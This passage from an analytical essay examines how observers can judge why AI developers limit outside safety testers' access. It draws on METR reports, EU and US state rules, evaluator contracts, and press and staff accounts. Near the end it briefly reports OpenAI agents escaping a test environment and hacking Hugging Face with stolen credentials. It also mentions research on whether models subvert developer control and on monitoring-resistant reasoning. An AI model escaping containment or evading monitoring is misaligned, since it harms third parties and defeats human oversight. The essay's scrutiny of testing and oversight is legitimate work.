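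Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope and transparency of its redactions, which may contain a general redaction policy. Even a clear policy would not settle whether a particular example met it.

In November Anthropic said it had asked for specific redactions because it worried about accelerating other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can partly check this reason. If a row described a measurement of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, the reason would be plausible, because a competitor would want that number. It would be much harder to see how publishing staff complaints about a safety review could speed up a rival. METR notes that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, which limits the check. Much of the hidden evidence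 also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, so publishing it might not have supported a clear conclusion.

A report may have had material removed even if it carries no redaction notice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR announced a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Several interesting supporting details were removed without notice. The companies could not block the whole report, which was an improvement on the earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week ahead only as a courtesy.

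Dates matter too, because a developer may revise its document after the tester criticises it. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and one from 3 March, and published a review of each with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) did much the same in May for a section on automated research. Someone quoting the first review might describe a gap that Anthropic had already agreed to close.

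### Counting the reasons

The count below shows how often METR's reports give a reason for limits on access. It covers the five reports published from June to November 2026 that evaluate individual models or assess Anthropic's claims about risk. It excludes METR's October red-teaming of OpenAI's monitoring because that work tested a security system. Within each report, the count includes only limits and reasons that appear in the opening note or summary, excluding footnotes and later sections. It would miss a reason given in an appendix, but so would most readers.

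| Report | Limit | Reason from the developer | Reason from the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI must approve publication | None | METR had received sensitive information |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | No deep access to internal systems | None | None |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September | API access for 10 business days | None | None |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September | Anthropic may edit the summary | None | None |
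| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Only the internal risk report to work from | None | Anthropic engaged the reviewers before it announced wider access |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic may redact or veto the review | None | None |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | It could accelerate other developers | None |
| METR on automated research, November | Anthropic may redact non-public information | None | None |

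Developers gave a reason for one of the eight limits, testers gave a reason for two, and neither gave one for the other five. The last row may be slightly unfair to Anthropic, since both November reports came from the same engagement and the reason it gave for the first may apply to the second.

All three reasons in the table concern information, either what a tester might reveal or how much it received. Nobody explains the ten days. Nobody mentions a launch date, a staff shortage or the cost of computing either, although these are among the most ordinary reasons for cutting a test short. They may still have played a part, since a company has much more incentive to explain why it blacked out half a page, which readers can see, than why a test ended when it did.

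The reason in the October row is timing. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed their terms before Anthropic announced fuller access for evaluators, and they expected later work to run on different terms. That explains why this team had less access than the next one would, but not why the older terms were so narrow.

Eight limits reported by one tester about two companies are too small a sample to support a percentage for the industry. The sample also leaves out the developers a critic might most want to know about. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. Twelve were done in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three cover Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' involvement. xAI has given METR access to and free use of its models, but the list includes no report on an xAI model.

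Counting caveats can make the most closed developer look best, because a company that gives a tester only ten days gets a caveat while one that admits no testers gets none. Before comparing developers, an observer should count the models that had no outside test.

A missing test can have several explanations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and METR lists no evaluation of that model. Anthropic might have declined one. METR had also begun moving towards periodic assessments of whole companies, which it deliberately separated from product releases, and it may have been busy with those. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, so both organisations may have thought another test a poor use of time.

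Two broader surveys of the industry help compare developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores companies on what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades their safety practices, partly from a questionnaire that the companies fill in. Both are designed to show which developers are open about outside testing. They help less with judging motive, because a developer can disclose that it gave a tester five days without explaining why it chose that limit.

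### Why testers may understate a limit

Testers usually know about a limit because they ran into it. They know the reason for it only if someone at the developer gave one, and that person may have been repeating a secondhand explanation. Most caveats give no reason, perhaps because the testers don't know it.

Testers also have reasons to be tactful. METR isn't short of money, as its *Updates* records around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, but donors can't give it access to unreleased models. METR says its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the frontier risk exercise and individual judgments along the way. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also let any company withdraw without the public finding out, up until the company approved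 the use of its non-public information.

METR adds that it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. That rule is sensible for a report about risk, but it would exclude nearly every claim about motives. A tester's suspicion that a company shortened a test to protect a launch date is hard to prove and has little bearing on whether the model is dangerous, so METR would probably leave it out even if it were well founded. METR also avoided comparing companies, though such comparisons are some of the best evidence of motive an outsider could have.

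Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

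The argument about authority is strong, and METR concedes much of it in its warning in the Sol report. Later events have weakened Gyges's mid-September suggestion that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. Over the next two months, METR called Anthropic's case against misalignment far from adequate, disagreed with the company about a warning threshold, and opened a report by telling readers that most of the best evidence was missing. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to open a report that way. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy that commits it to disclosing any conflict it can't remove, although disclosing a conflict doesn't resolve it.

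Testers also have a reason to report limits. METR, Apollo Research and others are campaigning for deeper access, and emphasizing what they could not see in a report helps the campaign. I expect this makes testers more willing to mention limits in general, but no less reluctant to accuse a particular company of a particular motive.

An observer who can reach the tester should ask about things the tester witnessed, such as whether it requested more time or deeper access, when it did so, and who replied. The observer should also ask whether the developer gave a reason then or only after a journalist called, and whether the answer changed after the model was released. A confidentiality agreement may rule out some of these questions, but a tester can often confirm whether it made a request at all. Even that would be new information about the ten days with Opus 5.5.

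## Find the rules and contracts that require a reason

Developers seldom volunteer a reason for limiting access, but a law or contract can require them to put one on record. Giving a false reason to a regulator is riskier than giving one to a journalist, so a required reason is usually better evidence of motive. But if the rules accept only certain reasons, a company will tend to describe its decision in those terms, even if its motive was different.

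### The EU code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an explanation. Developers can sign it voluntarily as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The relevant part, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such developers.

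Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model for serious risks, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. A company that used no outside evaluator must justify in its Model Report, the file it prepares for the EU's AI Office, how it met one of these conditions.

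Neither exception mentions theft, trade secrets or a launch date, so a signatory can't skip outside testing just by citing security. But under the code, evaluators qualify only if they have appropriate information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. A company that considered every available tester too easy to hack could claim that it found nobody qualified. The AI Office could check this by asking how the company searched and whom it turned down.

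The first exception might explain why some tests that outsiders would expect are missing, such as a METR evaluation of Claude Opus 5, even though their absence looks suspicious. If Anthropic relied on this exception to assess a risk without an outside evaluator, the code would require it to give the AI Office its justification.

Under the code, a company that gives outside evaluators little access must describe that access but need not justify it. For example, a signatory that allowed only ten business days would have to report that, but not explain why it fell short of the code's 20. The Model Report must state what access and resources the company's own testers and the outside testers received. Officials can compare what the two groups received, which helps them judge whether a tight schedule was the cause of the limited access. The company can also have the outside testers send their part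 directly to the AI Office.

Signatories to the code also agree to keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to show it to the AI Office on request. An official could use this to ask for the emails or minutes behind a refusal, although the company might argue that refusing one tester's request wasn't a key decision.

Almost none of this reaches the public. The AI Office normally gets the Model Report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to mention testers' access. An outside observer can still ask a company whether it filed a justification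 for having no evaluator, and which exception it used.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws produce more public records than the EU code, but the records contain less about access.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Under the EU's rules, such disclosures go to regulators instead, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law firm ZwillGen says a system card can serve as the SB 53 report. METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation would probably be enough to describe METR's involvement, and SB 53 doesn't require an explanation of why the test lasted ten days. A company that used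 no third-party evaluators can apparently report that without giving a reason.

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a company to give a reason when it redacts part of a document that the law makes it publish. The company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character and justification of the redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This should help to separate commercial reasons from security ones, which companies' own statements often mix. But the rule applies only to the company's own documents, so Anthropic would have to justify a redaction in its transparency report but not one in METR's report.

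The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the company's management of it. Falsely citing security as the reason for refusing a tester might count, though a company could argue that the statement concerned its relations with a contractor rather than its management of risk. Only the state attorney general can seek the civil penalties, so a refused tester couldn't use this rule to make the company disclose its real reason.

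New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audits, so New York's transparency reports should contain about as much information on outside testing as California's. All three states also require large developers to send officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents. These might include a security problem at a tester, but they aren't meant to explain why a developer limits access.

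Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must publish how much any third-party evaluators were involved, before or when it releases a model. From 2028 it must also hire an independent auditor every year. Advocates had wanted audits in New York and California as well. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law left them out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without robust outside verification, officials may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

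In Illinois, an auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework, the published document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The auditor doesn't have to test the model, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) includes third-party evaluations among the subjects the framework must address. If a company promises testers four weeks in its framework and gives them one, an auditor has good grounds to ask why, but those grounds are much weaker if the company promises outside testing only "where appropriate". The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. Both also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

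| Rule | What the company must report about outside testing | Reason for having none? | Reason for narrow access? | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Access, time and resources given to testers, and why it chose them | Yes, under one of two exceptions | No | AI Office; the public sees a summary at most |
| California SB 53 | Extent of testers' involvement | No | No | Public |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | No | No | Public |
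| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Extent of testers' involvement, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | No | No, unless an auditor asks | Public, with redactions |

### What Apollo and Transluce may tell the public

Contracts can fill some of these gaps, and testers have begun to publish their terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo Research announced in November for its work with OpenAI. Six Apollo employees will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports, one on which behaviour training rewards and one on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect misbehaviour. Each report will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

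OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable." However, an unfavourable finding about a company's internal models will nearly always rest on confidential information, so OpenAI could often cite confidentiality to remove evidence that also embarrassed it.

Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can judge those conclusions. Once the reports are out, an observer can use any such explanation to check whether the unfavourable conclusions lose more of their evidence than the favourable ones.

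The contract has a stricter rule for what OpenAI's employees say. Apollo can't publish information based on its discussions with them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule makes sense because an engineer may be wrong or may be speaking about another team's work. But it will often restrict the use of the best evidence of motive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that it didn't get a checkpoint because nobody had time to prepare it. Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or a document showed it.

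If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. A refusal would be weak evidence of concealment, since lawyers may be reluctant to certify even a true remark. An attested reason is more useful because it commits the company to a specific account. Later documents could contradict that account, and so could testimony from staff, whom the state laws partly protect.

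Apollo also has meta-transparency rights, and it has already spoken publicly about limits on its access, as EconoTimes reported on 4 December in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). But such rights don't oblige the developer to explain a limit.

Transluce's terms don't require OpenAI to give reasons for declining a request either, but they allow Transluce to appeal. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. An appeal would pressure someone at OpenAI to defend the refusal, perhaps in writing. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Outsiders won't see these documents, but they can ask Transluce whether it appealed and what happened.

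### A common standard for testers

Observers will struggle to compare developers if each tester describes the limits it works under differently. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on the minimum conditions evaluators should have. If other testers did the same, observers could compare developers' terms themselves instead of relying on testers to do it. METR, for example, prefers not to make such comparisons.

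The forum's separate conditions for embedded evaluators would reveal more about a developer's motives, because they allow redactions only to protect listed interests. A developer that accepted them would have to be able to tie each redaction to one of those interests, and a tester could reasonably ask which one.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this design, and one of the claims is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control. Limits on testing are easier to interpret under this design because Apollo can report which claim it could not check.

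### Can a reason be too dangerous to give?

Developers could object that explaining a security limit helps attackers. If a company says it refused access to activations because its logs can't distinguish a tester's download from a thief's, it tells thieves where to try. Even without giving details, a company that cites security when it refuses one tester but not another implies that the first is easier to hack, and criminals were already targeting METR this spring.

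Testers accept much of this objection in their own work. Apollo Research limits sensitive information to as few people as practical, and is careful about what it shares because its research could pose risks if the wrong people obtained it.

The usual reply is that a company can name the category of its reason without giving the details. The words "security" or "trade secrets" tell an attacker very little. California's redaction rule already works this way, since it requires a justification only as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. OpenAI has volunteered far more revealing information about containment failures at its testers, and Anthropic has done the same about state attackers, so it is hard to argue that answering a tester with the word "security" would be too dangerous.

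Naming a category such as "security" also proves little about motive, because a company that wanted to hide a rushed launch could name it too. The company would be more informative if it added who made the decision, when, and what would change it. For example, it could report that its security team refused access to activations on 3 November and would reconsider if the tester worked on site. That reveals no particular weakness, and an observer could later check whether a tester who agreed to work on site got the access. A company with an unrepaired flaw may need to withhold even this for a while, as METR did when it waited until the end of August to describe the spring's attacks.

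Developers will have to keep some reasons secret for longer, but they can give those in confidence to a regulator or a board committee. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that safety standards can develop if the public has to rely on judgments it can't examine. Research on loss of control of AI is so new that evaluators have no settled method for measuring the danger, and companies rarely make claims that anyone could cleanly verify.

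That is a strong argument against privately assessing the risk itself, but a weaker one against privately checking a company's reason. To find out why a company refused a tester, a committee needs the emails, the dates and the names of the people who took part in the decision, not a mature science of AI risk. It could then tell the public whether the stated reason matched the record, without repeating sensitive details.

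## Weigh press reports that rest on unnamed sources

When no law or contract makes a developer explain an access limit, the only public explanation may come from a journalist's unnamed sources. Their anonymity is no reason to disbelieve them, since many risk their jobs or break a confidentiality agreement by talking. But news stories tend to mix what these sources saw with why they think it happened, and readers can't ask them which is which.

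### The Financial Times on o3

The Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) on 11 April, shortly before OpenAI released o3. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that employees and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. It also reports the sources' explanation that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

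Testers know when they got access and when their results were due, so accounts from eight people are strong evidence that the time was short, particularly if they worked for different organisations. Fewer of them would have known why, because executives choose launch dates and outside testers are seldom in the room when they do. An employee might have heard a manager say that o3 had to come out before a rival's model, which would be evidence of motive, but The Decoder mentions no such conversation. Investing.com presents the race with competitors as background rather than as something the eight had said. Each source can check the dates independently, but having eight of them doesn't help much with motive, because any who work together may have picked up the same theory about the boss.

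The facts the sources reported are better evidence of schedule pressure than their opinions are. Employees and outsiders were both short of time, which fits an early launch date better than a fear of theft. This doesn't show that the company chose the date because of competitors, since OpenAI might have promised the model to customers or investors, or planned the date months before.

In response, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on testing for severe risks. The Decoder reports no denial that testers had only days. This mildly supports the figure, because OpenAI could easily have corrected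 it if it were badly wrong.

Automation probably doesn't explain why outsiders' tests were short, even if it sped up testing by OpenAI's own staff. If software now did in days what used to take months, testers should have been able to finish their usual work. The eight said instead that testing had become less thorough, and METR's caveat about its short test of o3 supports their account. OpenAI did not cite security in the replies that The Decoder reports, so it was not using security as a pretext there.

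The caveat supports the claim that testing time was short, but not the claimed reason, and it doesn't show that the time had shrunk. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* at first drew a comparison with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. On 27 April, it clarified that METR had not meant it had less time for o3 than for o1. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a reworded copy, preserves the clarification.

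Readers could check parts of the Financial Times story without relying on its unnamed sources. METR had already disclosed that OpenAI gave it an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before that model's release in February 2025. This fits both the complaint about time and a former employee's complaint that OpenAI was testing checkpoints instead of final models. OpenAI replied that the two were nearly identical. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve retraining the model on specialist data, only on older and weaker models. The published safety report for o3-mini is consistent with this, since, as The Decoder notes, it includes such a result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

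### The Washington Post on GPT-4o

A Washington Post investigation from July 2024, which the Sun Journal republished in full, has fewer sources but is better evidence of motive. Three people told the Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks, because the company's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o. The testers squeezed the work into one week, although employees complained.

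The Post also spoke to a representative of the preparedness team, the group responsible for these tests. He also stayed unnamed, but he defended the company. He confirmed that the testing took a single week and conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", but insisted that a week was enough. He said he saw in April that time would be tight and went to OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. The team began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

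Someone who took part in the decision gave this explanation, and it doesn't make his employer look good, because the leaders kept the date and fitted the testing around it.

His account also weakens the story's most quotable complaint, that OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. With a tested version in reserve, the company could expect to launch something in May whatever the results, so the early invitations are weaker evidence than they seem. The Post also reported that the employees had expected the model to pass but objected to the company treating the tests as an afterthought.

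The week covered OpenAI's catastrophic-risk tests, so quoting it as the time outsiders had would be a mistake. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to various snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before release. It could therefore be true both that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a week and that testing took months. The figures of six months for GPT-4 and a few days for o3 may differ partly because the six months cover a whole testing programme and the few days cover one group's share of it.

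### Politico on the UK institute

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK's AI Security Institute their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, summarised the story in its newsletter. People at the companies gave different reasons. Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-release testing a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Unnamed sources at the labs mentioned leaks of intellectual property and the risk of slower releases.

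The Center took this as a strong signal that companies will drop safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. The unnamed sources' remarks fit that reading, but Clark's remark could just as well refer to practical problems, and Meta's is about jurisdiction. Since the summary doesn't say which labs the unnamed sources worked for, an observer can't attribute any particular refusal to the commercial reasons they gave.

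The admission about slower releases is fairly credible because it makes the companies look bad. It also had a precedent in a February 2024 Financial Times report, relayed by China Daily, that quoted unnamed sources close to the companies. They wanted the institute to work faster and noted that its tests created no legal duty to delay a release. An anonymous source can therefore want shorter tests, although observers tend to picture a worried tester who wants more time.

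Politico's story also depended on a promise that may have been vaguer than it sounded. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced in November 2023 that governments and companies would work together on testing models before release, but nobody published the text of an agreement. Some newsletter readers doubted that the companies had committed to anything specific, and the Center revised the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly. If a company made no firm promise, its failure to share a model needs less explanation.

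AISI's own 2024 account is more positive than Politico's but compatible with it. The institute wrote that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. It had reason to be polite about them because it depended on their goodwill.

### What has changed since these reports

All three stories describe testing in 2024 and early 2025, and much of that is out of date. The UK institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing (The Star, 2026, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*), though by September the Financial Times was reporting a new dispute over the institute's access.

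METR also got more time with OpenAI's models. It had four weeks with GPT-5 before the August 2025 release, according to its report on Longterm Wiki, compared with one week for GPT-4.5. The increase came four months after the Financial Times story. Bad publicity may have contributed, but METR's own requests may have too.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025) records how companies answered a question about the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release. One company reported more than three weeks and another more than two. Because the question covered only the longest period, a company could have answered truthfully even if it gave its other testers only a few days.

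Some outside testing now happens well before launch. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no access terms. It reached agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce in November. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that a June 2026 executive order created a framework for the US government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the framework was still incomplete in late June.

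A leaked number of days is therefore less informative than it was in 2025, unless the journalist explains what period it covers. An evaluator could spend four months inside OpenAI but have only three days with the final version of a model. OpenAI could then accurately answer a correct story about the three days by saying that the evaluator was there for four months.

### How one report can look like ten

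Anyone who looks up the o3 story will find plenty of articles and very little separate reporting. Besides Investing.com and The Decoder, the outlets that ran it include:

- Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025)
- City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*
- ChainCatcher's *British media* (2025), on a cryptocurrency news site
- Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*
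- an article in Windows Central
- a ZDNET article, reposted as JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025)
- TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) and, on the same site two days later, TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025)

A Bahamian government trade site carried the Financial Times headline as well. That makes eleven pages from one investigation.

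Some of these articles obscure their common origin. Outsource Accelerator opens by citing "multiple sources familiar with the process", as though its own journalists had spoken to them. Both TechBriefly articles begin with eight people who "revealed" how little time they had. A hurried reader could easily count the same eight people several times.

The details also changed as the story spread:

| Detail | One version | Another version |
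|---|---|---|
| Who the eight were | People familiar with the testing (Investing.com, ChainCatcher) | Employees or outside testers who themselves had only days (ZDNET via JikGuard, TechBriefly) |
| Which rivals OpenAI was racing | Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, City AM) | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer (TechBriefly, Windows Central) |
| How long testing used to take | Six months for GPT-4 (The Decoder, City AM) | "Several months" as the normal time for new models (ZDNET via JikGuard, TechBriefly) |

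The change in how the eight people are described matters most for judging the story. People can be familiar with a company's testing without having done any of it, but the second version presents all eight as eyewitnesses. TechBriefly's sentence is so similar to ZDNET's that the change probably came from there.

The rewrites gave roughly the same short testing time, but different outlets named different rivals. We would expect this if the rewriters copied the number of days from the original story and filled in some of the motive themselves.

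Quotations and their attributions can also change when other outlets repeat them. One of the Post's sources on GPT-4o said, "We basically failed at the process." The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* attributed this to an anonymous employee, although the Post had described its three sources only as people familiar with the matter. Tech Edition's *Safety concerns continue to plague OpenAI* then dropped "basically" from the quotation, which makes the admission sound more absolute.

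Corrections to a news story often don't reach the articles that repeat it. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* still says METR tested o3 for a notably shorter time than o1, and cites the Financial Times story as support. All Global News kept TechCrunch's correction but reworded its quotation from METR without removing the quotation marks, so readers have to check METR's original text to find out what it wrote.

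A later article adds evidence if its journalist asked somebody new, as Obsolete did when it approached OpenAI. The Post and Financial Times stories should also count as two separate reports, because different newspapers investigated different models nine months apart, though they may share a source or two.

### Questions to put to the next report

These cases suggest six questions:

- How many sources are there, and could each have observed the fact separately? Eight separate deadlines are worth more than eight repetitions of one rumour.
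- What was their position? Someone who attended the meeting where the company set the limit can speak about motive, while a tester can usually speak only about the limit.
- What do they stand to gain? Testers want more time and freedom, companies want fewer delays, and a former employee may have lost an argument. An admission that hurts the speaker's own side deserves extra weight.
- Did the journalist see documents, such as a contract, an email or a schedule?
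- Did the developer answer the specific claim? "We take safety seriously" doesn't answer a question about the number of days.
- Do the later accounts contain new reporting, or do they all lead back to one story?

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) is a useful report to try them on. It appeared on 13 October and relies mainly on two people familiar with talks between the labs and evaluators. They said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

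Two sources are few, but people close to a negotiation are likely to hear the reasons each side gives. The stated reason they heard could still have been a bargaining position. Reuters doesn't reveal which side the two were on. If they sided with the evaluators, publicity during the talks would have helped them, especially as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a month earlier that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control."

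The measures under discussion are better evidence of motive than the stated concern. One of the two sources said they included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for two labs at once. That ban would help keep secrets from a rival but wouldn't soften an embarrassing finding, so it points to trade secrets rather than image, though only one person reported it. A separate source, with knowledge of past dealings, said that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Protecting trade secrets could therefore remove unflattering evidence even if nobody intended that.

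Reuters also saw a contract, which Stan (2026) describes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. The contract states that the labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. At least some labs had apparently accepted looser terms than the two sources described.

Both companies answered the specific claim. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, and that it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while they learned how its models work. Anthropic's answer is hard to reconcile with METR's published terms. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since at least the spring, yet Anthropic could still veto the review METR published a week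 after the Reuters story.

The sources' information was also going out of date quickly. They said both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by the 8th, five days before the story ran. For OpenAI's position at the end of the year, the terms that Apollo Research and Transluce published in November are a better source.

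## Weigh letters and testimony from current and former staff

Some insiders put their names to what they report, in an open letter, a social media post or testimony to lawmakers. Readers can then find out what job the person had, and so what he or she could have seen.

### What an insider can know

Current and former employees may know facts that rarely leave the company and can distinguish a pretext from a real motive. An outsider may learn only that a test lasted ten days, but an employee may have been in the meeting where that length was chosen. Employees can also find out how long the company's own testers had, whether anyone consulted the security team, and whether a tester's request ever reached a person who could grant it. They may remember whether the official explanation existed before the refusal or appeared only after a journalist called.

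Most employees don't have direct knowledge of why their company limits outside testing. A researcher who trains models may know no more about the company's talks with METR than someone who reads METR's reports. Insiders also guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI's risks, and of the communications and lobbying teams' growing influence over what they could publish. He could have seen this himself while he worked there, but he only suspected that other safety researchers had resigned because they shared his worry that OpenAI wasn't ready for what it was building.

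Staff whom a company has dismissed or overruled have a reason to see bad faith in its decisions. Those who still work there risk their jobs by criticising it, and perhaps a large part of their savings, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares. Former staff who still hold shares can also have a financial reason to keep quiet. An observer should therefore check whether a critic still holds shares, has sold them, or now works for an organisation that wants more outside testing.

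Confidentiality duties distort accounts less visibly. Staff bound by them leave out the names, dates and documents that a reader could check and make only general accusations, so an honest witness under a strict agreement can sound like someone with nothing specific to report.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

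Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of OpenAI's worst incident of the year. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company revealed in July that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, with login details they had stolen. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang had co-led the programme that writes OpenAI's safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up.

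On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source for a September article in The Information about new models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such models. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

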